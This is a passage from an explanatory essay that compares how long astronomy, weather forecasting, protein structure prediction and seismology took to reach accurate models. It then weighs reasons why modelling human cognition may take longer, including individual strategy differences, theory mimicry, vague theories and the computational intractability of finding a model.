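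Although the "zero-trained" model wasn't trained on brain data, the team drew on plenty of it in designing the model, revising the design until it obeyed known facts about brains, such as how rhythms synchronise neurons. Many learning rules could also produce a similar learning curve on a two-category task.

The best evidence for the model is an unexpected match with the monkey recordings. About 20% of the model's neurons predicted the wrong answer, and they grew stronger as it learned. The team took this for a quirk until they went back to the recordings and found the same thing. They suggest that such neurons keep alternatives available in case the rules change. It would be good to see the finding replicated in another laboratory's monkeys, because it comes from one laboratory's data, and Miller and several colleagues have founded a company to sell applications of the model.

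### From circuits to human thought

None of these models predicts how a person will answer a question, choose between gambles or remember a list. Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012, probably comes closest. It has 2.5 million simulated neurons and can do eight simple tasks. Like people, it recalls the first and last items on a list better than the ones in between. But its builders worked out the connections the tasks required instead of copying them from a brain.

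Zanichelli and colleagues call a brain model a simulation if it only matches the system's outputs, and an emulation if it also produces them through the same internal causes. They scored existing brain models on ten features, and none did well on all of them. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains.

Mapping has become much cheaper. The original worm diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) is therefore more hopeful about simulating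 small animals than people in the next few years.

Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its wiring. Nobody has simultaneously recorded 90% of an animal's neurons individually. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm, and they are usually too slow to catch every impulse. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Anatomists can spend years slicing a dead brain as finely as they like, but researchers can reach a living person's neurons only during medical treatment, a tiny patch at a time.

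## How long did other sciences take to build accurate models?

The researchers who promised a thinking program or a simulated human brain within ten years all missed their deadlines, in the earliest cases by decades. They were overconfident, but the work may not have been unusually slow, because other sciences have also needed a long time to turn a good idea into accurate predictions. Astronomers, weather forecasters and protein scientists have mostly succeeded, while seismologists have not. The comparison includes seismology because a list of only successes would suggest that every field succeeds if it keeps trying.

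This section compares sciences by four dates: when someone proposed calculating the answer, when someone first built a model that gave numbers, when the predictions became useful, and when they came close to the practical limit of accuracy. A model is at that limit when its errors cannot get much smaller because the measurements are imprecise or the thing being modeled is itself unpredictable. For models of human cognition, this limit is called the noise ceiling.

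### Planetary motion

In the fourth century BC, Greek astronomers began trying to explain the movements of the planets with combinations of steady circular motions. This was difficult because a planet like Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars but turns back for a couple of months about every two years. By about 200 BC they had an answer, the epicycle, a small circle that carries the planet around while the circle's centre travels around the Earth on a larger one. *From heliocentrism to epicycles* (2022) puts the largest error of simple versions of this model at around 10 degrees for Mars, about twenty times the width of the full Moon.

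Around AD 150 Ptolemy, an astronomer in Alexandria, let the centre of the small circle speed up and slow down as it moved around the large one. This worked well enough for astronomers to use his system for some 1,400 years. In his model of Mars, the large circle has a radius of 60 units and the small one a radius of 39.5. The ratio is 1.519, close to the true ratio of Mars's orbit to the Earth's, which is 1.524. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (2015) lists a similar match for Jupiter, 5.217 against a true value of 5.204. Although Ptolemy denied that the Earth goes around the Sun, the small circle worked because it reproduced that yearly motion.

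Ptolemy's model of the Moon predicted its direction fairly well, but other predictions showed that the mechanism was wrong. The model made the Moon's distance vary by almost a factor of two, so the Moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times, and anyone could see that it doesn't. Astronomers kept using the model because they mostly needed to know the Moon's direction.

Ptolemy's system survived partly because measurements were poor. According to *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017), star positions in both Ptolemy's catalogue and the one produced by Ulugh Beg's observatory in Samarkand in 1437 are off by about one degree. In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe reduced the error to one or two arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). Johannes Kepler used Tycho's records to study Mars. He found a circular orbit that gave the right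 directions to within about two arcminutes but put Mars at the wrong distances. When he corrected the distances, the directions were off by up to eight arcminutes. Ptolemy could not have detected an error that small, but Tycho's data were accurate enough to reveal it, and in 1609 Kepler published an elliptical orbit instead. *Determining planetary positions in the sky for ±50 years* (2009) shows that plain ellipses with modern values place the planets to within about a degree for fifty years in either direction.

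Isaac Newton explained the planets' elliptical orbits with a law of gravity in 1687, more than 1,500 years after Ptolemy made useful predictions without one. The law also let astronomers calculate how planets pull one another off course. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, so Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that spot.

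Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury, whose orbit slowly swivels around the Sun. The pull of the known planets left about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained, which would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. He proposed another unseen planet, and several astronomers reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the discrepancy in 1915:

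extra turn per orbit = 6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e is how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, this gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it completes each century. No number in the formula can be adjusted to fit the observations. Radar and spacecraft have since made the measurements far more precise, and *Updated IAA RAS Planetary Ephemerides-EPM2011 and Their Use in Scientific Research* (2013) reports that its tables of planetary positions still match the observations to within the expected measurement errors.

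### Weather

Meteorologists knew the physics of the atmosphere before they could use it to predict the weather. *Richardson's Forecast* (Lynch, 2022) describes how the American Cleveland Abbe in 1901 and the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes in 1904 each listed the equations that govern the atmosphere and proposed solving them forward in time from current conditions. Neither tried it, because they had few observations and no practical way to do the arithmetic.

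The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate a weather forecast by hand. He divided the atmosphere into columns of five cells each and worked out how two columns over central Europe would change in six hours, which took him about two years. His forecast, published in 1922, had the pressure near Munich changing by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of total atmospheric pressure, when it actually barely changed. He also estimated that it would take 64,000 people working by hand to calculate the weather as fast as it happened.

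Richardson's method was sound, but small errors in the wind measurements distorted his results. Surface pressure changes when more air flows into a column than out of it, and the two flows almost cancel. If 1,000 units flow in and 999 flow out, the column gains 1, but overestimating the inflow by 1% raises the calculated gain to 11. The wind errors had a similar effect, and they added fast waves to Richardson's starting data that the real atmosphere didn't contain. When Lynch later smoothed these waves out of the same data, Richardson's method gave a pressure change of less than 1 hectopascal, close to the actual change.

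In 1950, Jule Charney's team at Princeton avoided the problem by using a simpler equation that can't produce such waves. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) reports that they worked for 33 days and nights on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Their four forecasts, all for past days, were realistic but took about as long to compute as the weather took to happen. Lynch has since rerun one of them on an old Nokia phone in under a second.

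Computing power was the main limit for the next two decades. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, note that forecasters could not solve the full set of equations until the 1970s. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), forecasts for more than a day ahead were still of doubtful use around 1970. By 1980, a three-day forecast was about as good as a one-week forecast is now. According to both sources, forecasts have gained about one day of range per decade.

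Once computers could handle the equations, forecasters needed a better picture of the starting state. Satellites covered the oceans, but they measure radiation, which forecasters have to convert into temperatures and humidity. A technique called 4D-Var adjusts the starting state until a short forecast matches all the observations from the past several hours as closely as possible. Developing it took more than ten years, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began using it in 1997. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean, had always been worse than those for the north, but they caught up after 1999.

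The newest models, such as AIFS, which ECMWF put into regular service in February 2025, learn from past weather instead of solving the equations. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) explain in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that it uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then uses its own output to forecast further. Training takes about three days, and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on a single chip. An earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, which the team fixed by building physical limits into the model. The American weather agency NOAA runs similar models, and Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that they may add 18 to 24 hours of range. At the old rate, that gain would take a decade.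 Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that a Google DeepMind model also beat the official American forecasts of hurricane tracks in 2026.

These models still depend on physics because they learn from a record of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with forecasts from its physics model. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a real-time trial of a system that skips that combining step, so the dependence may not last.

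Researchers disagree about how well learned models predict record-breaking weather, which the training data can't contain. Part of the problem is that a model trained to reduce squared error rarely predicts an extreme. If a storm is equally likely to bring 0 or 40 millimetres of rain, for example, the single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 20. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics models tend to win when the score counts only extremes that happened, and learned models tend to win when it penalizes false alarms more than misses.

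A fairer comparison uses models that give a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that such learned models were clearly better than ECMWF's physics model at forecasting record heat in every region studied. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports the same for most of the other weather variables it examined. But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that the physics model was substantially better than ECMWF's own learned model, although correcting both for their usual errors removed much of the difference. The best learned models have probably overtaken physics models on most measures, within about four years of the first serious attempts and more than 70 years after ENIAC.

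Scientists are uncertain how much further ahead they can forecast the weather. In 1966, Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model doubled about every five days, and they used this to estimate a limit of roughly two weeks. If errors always grew at that rate, halving the error in the starting state would extend forecasts by another five days. But very small errors grow faster, and Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts to only about 15 days.

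*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) disputes the two-week limit. The researchers took past forecasts from a learned model, GraphCast, and adjusted the starting state until each forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for 33 days, but the researchers had to know the outcome to find the adjustments. When they gave the same starting states to a different model, its error fell by 21% at best, compared with 86% at ten days for GraphCast. Many of the adjustments therefore seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. ECMWF now runs experimental forecasts for up to six weeks ahead, but these indicate only whether a week is likely to be milder or wetter than usual (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

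### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme and found that it could refold outside a cell and work as before. He proposed that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. If so, a computer should be able to work out the shape from the sequence. In 1975 Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel published an early simulation of folding for a protein of 58 amino acids.

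By the early 1990s several groups were reporting rapid progress in predicting protein structures. Some of the successes were probably "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the answers, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). In 1994 John Moult and other scientists therefore set up CASP, a blind trial that has run every two years since. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure share its sequence but keep the structure secret. Modellers submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the real structures without knowing which group made which prediction.

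The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. A score of about 20 is close to random, and a score of 50 means that the overall shape is right. A prediction that scores above 95 is as good as a laboratory measurement.

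| Round | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CASP1 | 1994 | Essentially random for hard targets (proteins unlike any known structure) |
| CASP2 | 1996 | Small signs of progress on hard targets |
| CASP3 to CASP5 | 1998–2002 | Gains, mainly for proteins with distant relatives of known structure |
| CASP6 to CASP11 | 2004–2014 | Little overall progress |
| CASP12 | 2016 | Best scores around 40 on hard targets |
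| CASP13 | 2018 | Best scores over 60 on hard targets |
| CASP14 | 2020 | AlphaFold 2 has a median of 92.4 over all targets, and usually scores over 80 on the hardest |
| CASP15 | 2022 | Large gains for complexes of several proteins |
| CASP16 | 2024 | The best predictions get every single-protein fold right, but many complexes are still poor |

By 2016, these scores had barely improved in fourteen years. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind, came four years later. One assessor said that the group behind it had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues had failed for almost a decade to work out one protein's structure from their X-ray data, but they solved it readily once they had AlphaFold 2's prediction.

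Much of the groundwork was an old idea about evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and one of them mutates, a change in the other can often repair the damage. Pairs that change together across related proteins are therefore likely to be neighbours, and knowing enough neighbouring pairs determines the shape. For years this worked badly, because two amino acids can also change together without touching, for example if both touch a third. Around 2010 researchers began analysing all the pairs at once, which separated direct links from indirect ones. From 2017 neural networks did this better and also estimated the distances between amino acids. The method needs many related sequences for each protein, which cheap gene sequencing had supplied. Simulating the physics of folding had helped with some small proteins but not with large ones.

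Biologists then had the same argument about explanation that psychologists later had about Centaur. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it. Lupas and colleagues think the objection that a solution should bring understanding is mostly a dispute over wording, but they agree that much of the wider folding problem remains open.

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a target that was a shortened piece of a virus protein. Cutting the protein had probably changed how the piece folds, but most groups predicted the shape it would have had in the full-length protein. Models that are excellent on natural proteins can therefore still fail when an experimenter changes one. Predicting the effects of experimental changes is also the hardest standard for models of people to meet.

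The structures of other kinds of molecule remain difficult to predict. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* reports that modellers got only partly good predictions for half of the complexes in 2024, and that over 30% were highly difficult. Predictions for RNA, a relative of DNA, still depend on having a similar known structure to copy. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* found no significant improvement for single RNA molecules. When several RNA molecules join together, even the best models rarely get the overall shape right, according to *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*.

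For the 2026 round, CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) lists antibodies bound to their targets as a "major failure area". Predictions of drug-like molecules bound to proteins often fall short of experimental accuracy, and the organisers are also expanding their tests on proteins that switch between shapes. 毛 and 杨's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first on several tasks, including the antibody one. It gives rankings but no scores, so the winning predictions may still be inaccurate.

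### Earthquakes

A useful earthquake prediction must give the time, place and size within narrow limits. In 1884 the American geologist Grove Karl Gilbert published a theory that strain builds up along a fault until the rock slips. He warned the people of Salt Lake City that they lived beside such a fault, but he didn't try to predict when an earthquake would happen.

In the 1970s, some leading seismologists expected to have working earthquake predictions within about ten years. Soviet scientists had reported that seismic waves slowed down in the rock before an earthquake and then sped up again. In 1973 American seismologists suggested that this happens because rising stress opens tiny cracks in the rock and water later seeps into them. They also proposed that the longer the change in wave speed lasts, the larger the coming earthquake. In February 1975 Chinese officials evacuated people from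 Haicheng hours before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake.

In July 1976 an earthquake killed more than 240,000 people in Tangshan, another Chinese city, with no official warning. More careful measurements elsewhere mostly failed to find the changes in wave speed. The Haicheng earthquake had been unusually easy to predict because hundreds of small shocks came before the large one.

The American test case was Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years, so the next was due around 1988. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey forecast with 95% confidence that it would come before 1993. The Survey installed instruments throughout the area and waited for the earthquake.

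The earthquake came in September 2004. Bakun and Lindh had predicted the place and size correctly but missed the time by more than eleven years, and the instruments recorded no clear warning. The earlier gaps had varied from 12 to 32 years, which should have been a reason for caution. *Mapping finite-fault slip with spatial correlation* (2024) notes that the 1966 and 2004 earthquakes broke nearly the same patch of the fault but started at opposite ends of it. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012) criticises the forecast's underlying assumption that a given stretch of fault tends to produce similar earthquakes repeatedly.

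In the 1970s, seismologists hoped to predict earthquakes, but the US Geological Survey now states that nobody has ever predicted a major one. Seismologists instead publish probabilities, such as a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco area between 2014 and 2043. They can also forecast roughly how many aftershocks will follow a large earthquake, and warning systems can detect an earthquake after it starts and alert people farther away a few seconds before the shaking reaches them. Engineers and emergency services use these forecasts and warnings.

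### The dates compared

| | Planetary motion | Weather | Structure of single proteins | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | About 370 BC | 1904 | 1961 | 1884 |
| First quantitative model | About 200 BC | 1922 | 1975 | 1973 |
| First useful accuracy | About AD 150 | About 1980, for three days ahead | 2018 | Not reached |
| Near the practical limit | 1915 | Not reached | 2020 | Not reached |
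| Years from problem to useful accuracy | About 520 | 76 | 57 | More than 142 |
| Years from problem to practical limit | About 2,280 | More than 122 | 59 | More than 142 |

Several of these dates are debatable. If a one-day weather forecast is enough, useful accuracy came a decade or two earlier, and biologists were already getting useful structures in the 1990s for proteins with close relatives of known structure. Smaller problems can also take less time, as Hodgkin and Huxley needed only thirteen years to model the nerve impulse. Cognitive science, counted from the Logic Theorist, is now 70 years old, roughly the time the two modern successes took to become useful, so its record so far isn't unusually slow.

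The fields also progressed very differently over these intervals. Weather forecasts improved steadily for forty years, while protein predictions stagnated for fourteen years and then improved greatly over the next four.

### Does public scoring cause progress?

CASP's organisers and many outsiders credit the blind trials with much of the success in predicting protein structures. The trials ended the practice of "predicting" structures that were already known, and showed which methods worked. They also gave a newcomer like DeepMind a clear target and made its result hard to dismiss.

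Weather forecasters get the same benefit every day, because they can compare each forecast with what happened. Bauer and colleagues give an example from February 2014, when a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Researchers traced the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to the observed weather, the error over Europe fell by about half. This showed them which data were missing, which they could not have learned from a single overall score.

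Scoring can't supply missing data, though. CASP ran throughout the fourteen-year standstill, and progress resumed only when researchers had enough sequences and a better way to analyse them. Seismologists have had a similar scheme since 2007, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which registers forecasts in advance and checks them against later earthquakes. It has helped them weed out bad forecasts, but they still can't predict earthquakes, because nobody can measure the stress on a fault ten kilometres down and large earthquakes are very rare in any one place. Parkfield provided one test in 38 years, a period in which a weather forecaster could test nearly 14,000 daily forecasts.

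Blind trials thus seem to speed up progress in fields that already have good data, and to keep researchers in other fields from overstating how accurate their models are. Astronomers managed without an organised contest, but anyone could check their predictions against the sky. Kepler announced that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi watched it happen from Paris.

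### Which conditions cognitive science had

All three successful fields had better data before their major gains. Astronomers had Tycho's measurements, weather forecasters had satellite observations, and protein researchers had large collections of sequences and structures. Computing power was essential for weather and proteins but not for planets. Knowing the underlying equations was not always necessary or sufficient. Weather forecasters had them for decades before they could use them, Ptolemy modeled planetary motion without them, and AlphaFold 2 learned from examples instead of simulating the physics.

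| Condition | 1956 | 1986 | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | No | Rough ones for memory and learning | Rough ones for single tasks | Rough ones for single tasks |
| Dense data | No | No | For a few tasks | For many tasks, if they can be written as text |
| Computing power | No | For small networks | Yes | Yes |
| Public scoring | No | No | For choices between gambles | For gambles and object recognition |

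By this account, cognitive science met none of the four conditions when Simon and Newell made their predictions, and it has had both ample computing power and large data sets for only about ten years. There is still little data on each person. Psych-201 has about 125 responses per participant, and data sets of this kind leave out most of what people do.

Public scoring is the easiest condition to improve. The choice prediction competitions were blind, but they covered only gambles and similar choices. Binz and his colleagues tested Centaur and CORE on experiments whose results already existed. CASP reports using about 1,300 targets in sixteen rounds, or roughly 80 per round. It gets them from laboratories that were going to do the work anyway and agree to keep the results secret for a few months. Psychologists run far more than 80 experiments in the two years between rounds. If some psychologists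 published their instructions before collecting data, modellers could submit predictions before anyone had done the tasks.

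## Why might cognition take longer than other subjects?

Even with better data and blind trials, psychologists could progress more slowly than weather forecasters did if minds are harder to model than the atmosphere. Researchers have offered at least six reasons why minds might be harder. Most would only delay an accurate model, but two would set limits that more time could not remove.

| Argument | What it implies if it is right | Models affected |
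|---|---|---|
| People can do the same task in different ways | Delay | All, but mechanistic models most |
| Different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour | A permanent limit on what behaviour alone can show | Mechanistic models only |
| Theories are too vague to refute | Delay | All models built from theories |
| Experiments are too narrow to combine | Delay | Mainly general models of behaviour |
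| Finding a model is computationally intractable | A permanent limit on methods that always work | All |
| The field is badly organised | Delay | All |

### People choose their own methods

Unlike a planet, which can't switch to a different way of moving, a person can do the same task by different methods. Someone adding 38 and 47 might add the tens and the units separately, or add 40 and 47 and subtract 2, and the two methods take different times and lead to different mistakes. Newell suspected that this was why the normal methods of science might not be enough for psychology. In the paper where he doubted that thirty more years of experiments would add up to a coherent theory, he told experimenters to know the method a subject is using and to "never average over methods", because averaging would produce garbage or, worse, a regularity that isn't real.

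His classic example was the learning curve. Suppose a group of people are learning one foreign word. On one theory, they learn gradually, and each attempt closes 30% of the remaining gap between knowing nothing and knowing the word perfectly. On another, they learn suddenly. Each attempt gives them a 30% chance of getting the word, and from then on they always remember it. After n attempts, both theories predict the same average score:

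average score = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

The average is then 30% after one attempt, 51% after two and 66% after three. It rises smoothly even if every person jumps from 0 to 100%. A researcher has to look at individual records to tell the theories apart. Gradual learners keep improving before their last mistake, while sudden learners don't improve until they get it.

Among the papers he was discussing, Newell found two in which averaging could have hidden important results. David Klahr had timed people saying how many dots they saw in a small group, and each extra dot seemed to take 66 milliseconds. When he kept only one person's answers from trials with no eye movements, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. In Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard's study of people mentally rotating shapes, averaging over the starting positions turned a curve into a straight line. Both studies also reported the unmixed data, so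 readers could see the difference.

Newell also proposed a solution. People choose their methods but have to carry them out with the same mental machinery, which rules out most methods. A researcher who knows that machinery, the person's goals and the structure of the task should be able to narrow the methods to a small set, then design an experiment to find out which one the person used. This is a large part of the argument for cognitive architectures like ACT-R. Researchers can also fit models to each person separately. Cheap computing has made this easy, but it requires many responses from each person.

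The problem is less serious for a model that only has to predict behaviour. If 60% of people use one method and 40% use another, a model can predict the overall pattern without distinguishing the two groups. But it may fail if time pressure or a larger reward changes how many people use each method.

### Different mechanisms, same behaviour

Researchers can tell sudden learners from gradual ones by looking at each person's responses. John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, described a harder case, in which two theories predict the same responses from every person. In the 1970s, psychologists were debating whether people who imagine an object use something like a picture or something more like a list of statements. Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour could never settle the question.

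He used another of Cooper and Shepard's experiments, in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. The further the letter is from upright, the longer they usually take, as though they were turning a picture in their heads. In a picture model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares. The model rotates the grid a little at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored copy. In a statement model, the letter is a list of facts about its lines, including their lengths and angles. This model turns the letter by changing only the numbers that give its orientation, also a little at a time. Both models take longer when the letter is further from upright.

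Anderson's general argument needs only a way to translate each picture into its own list of statements and back again. Call the translation f, the reverse translation f⁻¹, and any mental step in the picture theory T. The statement theory can then use this step:

T* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply T, translate forward with f

After every step, the statement theory contains an exact translation of whatever the picture theory contains, so the two always give the same answer. They also take the same time if the imitating theory's steps are fast enough to leave time for the translations. In practice, there is usually a simpler imitation that doesn't translate anything, as with the letter.

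The computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth objected almost immediately. In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), he argued that Anderson's conclusions did not follow from his theorem. Among other things, he disputed the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. For example, if two different pictures had the same description, nobody could tell which picture to translate it back into.

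Comparing response times across many tasks can narrow the choice of theories. In any one task, a theorist is free to choose how long each step takes. But to account for fast operations on pictures, a theory that the mind stores information as statements may have to assume that it processes statements about pictures faster than other statements, with no good reason for the difference. Anderson thought such evidence might show whether the mind uses one format or several, but not what the formats are.

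He expected brain data to help more in principle than in practice. He imagined scientists finding a grid on the brain's surface that matched the picture of an object, but thought such direct evidence unlikely. Parts of the visual cortex turned out to be fairly close to such a grid, since neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points on the cortex. In 1999 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues reported that disrupting one of these areas with magnetic pulses made people worse at tasks with striped patterns, whether they were looking at the stripes or imagining them. Zenon Pylyshyn, the leading critic of the picture theory, replied that activity in a map-like area doesn't show that people use it as a picture.

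Mimicry permanently limits anyone who wants to identify the mechanism from behaviour alone. It doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, because two perfect mimics make the same predictions. Anderson himself did not think psychologists should give up. An experiment can still show that a model is wrong, and it then refutes all the model's mimics too. He also pointed out that in 1978 no model of either kind came close to explaining all the known results on imagery.

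### Theories that nobody can refute

Anderson's argument is about theories precise enough to run as programs, but many psychological theories are much vaguer. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), the American psychologist Paul Meehl complained that researchers in "soft" areas such as personality and social psychology lost interest in theories and moved on without refuting them or building on them.

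Meehl compared these theories to a theory of climate that predicts only that it will rain sometime in April. Nobody would be impressed if it rained, but they would be if the theory gave the right number of rainy days, and even more so if it correctly predicted which days. Psychologists usually predict only that one group will score higher than another, or that two things are related. With a large enough sample, a worthless theory that predicts which group will score higher will be right about half the time, because almost everything is at least slightly related to everything else. In an earlier paper, Meehl reported that among 45 miscellaneous facts about some 55,000 Minnesota school students, from birth order to interest in woodworking, 91% of the pairs had a statistically significant relationship.

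Better data therefore make it easier for this kind of prediction to pass a test. In astronomy, better data had the opposite effect. Tycho Brahe's more accurate measurements ruled out the circular orbit for Mars that poorer ones would have allowed.

Between 2019 and 2021, a new group of papers declared a "theory crisis". Psychologists had discovered over much of the previous decade that many published findings did not replicate, and these papers argued that better statistics would not be enough. In *A problem in theory* (2019), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich wrote that without a general framework, researchers can't tell which results should surprise them. Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky (2019) argued that many theories are only loosely connected to the hypotheses tested, so a failed prediction is weak evidence against the theory. Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann (2021) added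 that psychologists have too few robust findings to constrain their theories and often can't be sure what their instruments measure.

These complaints fit some parts of psychology much better than others. Research on learning from prediction errors has accumulated for more than fifty years. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation very close to the slot machine rule, except that an animal adds up its expectations from everything it can see or hear. Suppose a rat has learned separately that a light and a tone each predict one food pellet. If both now come on together, the rat expects two pellets. It gets one, so the prediction error is −1, and with a learning rate of 0.3 the value of each signal falls from 1 to 0.7. The rat should therefore respond less to the light afterwards, even though food has followed it every time. Experiments confirmed this prediction.

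In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that a later version of the rule explained the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys, and CORE still uses prediction errors. Research on short-term memory has accumulated differently. In 2018 Oberauer, Lewandowsky and many colleagues published an agreed list of findings that any model should explain, so a new model can no longer succeed by explaining only the effects its author chooses.

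Meehl's criticism is therefore a reason to expect delay, but it mostly doesn't apply to computational models, which have to make numerical predictions. It still helps explain why so little of the large psychology literature has been useful to the people who build these models.

### Experiments that don't add up

Even precise theories are hard to compare if researchers test them in experiments that differ in many ways at once. Suppose one laboratory finds that groups solve problems better than individuals, and another finds the opposite. The groups may have differed in size, in how much time they had or in which problems they worked on, so nobody can tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

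Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues took up Newell's complaint in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, which appeared online in 2022. They propose that researchers first list all the ways experiments on a question could differ, such as group size and time pressure. Each combination of settings is one possible experiment. Researchers would then run a large sample of these experiments with the same procedure, and judge theories by how well they predict the results of untested combinations.

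The Choices13k collection comes close to this, but gambles are unusually easy to vary. An experiment that can differ in 20 ways, with only two settings for each, has more than a million versions, and every version needs participants. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest using a statistical model to choose the most informative experiments to run next. Mario Gollwitzer and Johannes Prager objected in a published commentary that the space of possible experiments is infinite and that researchers would get lost in it. Researchers also need a theory of what matters before they can decide which differences to include.

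Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, are more concerned about how much experiments differ from ordinary life. They cite a study in which people made very different decisions about a trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save several) in virtual reality than when they read about it. If the way a dilemma is presented changes people's decisions that much, a model fitted to the written version may not predict well what they would actually do.

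They propose starting with a simple experiment and making it more natural in stages, while requiring the same model to predict people's behaviour throughout. Researchers can widen something that the experiment already varies, for example by using many everyday objects instead of a few simple shapes. They can also add something new. If people are judging whether a written sentence is grammatical, for example, researchers might play the sentence aloud or put another sentence before it to give context. Software that generates realistic images and virtual worlds now lets researchers make experiments more natural while still controlling the details.

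Carvalho and Lampinen want to keep simple experiments, and they don't think a black-box model trained directly on experimental data should be the goal. Their paper sets out a programme, so most of the evidence about whether it produces better theories is still to come. The programme is also in tension with Newell's first rule, because a more natural task usually gives people more methods to choose from.

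Both proposals would take a lot of time and money, but neither is a reason to think an accurate model is impossible. They matter most for a general model of behaviour, which has to work outside the experiments that produced its data.

### Is the search itself too hard?

In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) ask how hard it would be to explain the mind if psychologists had none of the problems described so far. They imagine a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who has perfect records of how someone behaved in many situations. She has to find an explanation that fits the records, is of a type she considers plausible and is short enough to publish.

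If explanations can be any length, then for some ways of writing them, no algorithm can solve Dr. Conjectura's problem. If their length is limited, she could in principle go through every possible explanation, but Rich and colleagues proved that the problem is still intractable in general. The time that any method needs in the worst case grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If she happened to find a good explanation, however, she could check it quickly.

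Finding an accurate model can be much harder than checking one. As a simplified example, suppose a model involves 30 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether memories fade, and testing one version takes a second. There are about a billion versions, so testing them all would take about 34 years. With 40 decisions, it would take about 35,000 years.

Rich and colleagues also found that accepting an explanation that fits only half of the data doesn't get around the problem. Restricting the search to one architecture, such as ACT-R, helps only if the architecture is extremely simple. They conclude that no fixed procedure can replace scientific judgement and that the field should support many different approaches, but they don't conclude that cognitive science is hopeless.

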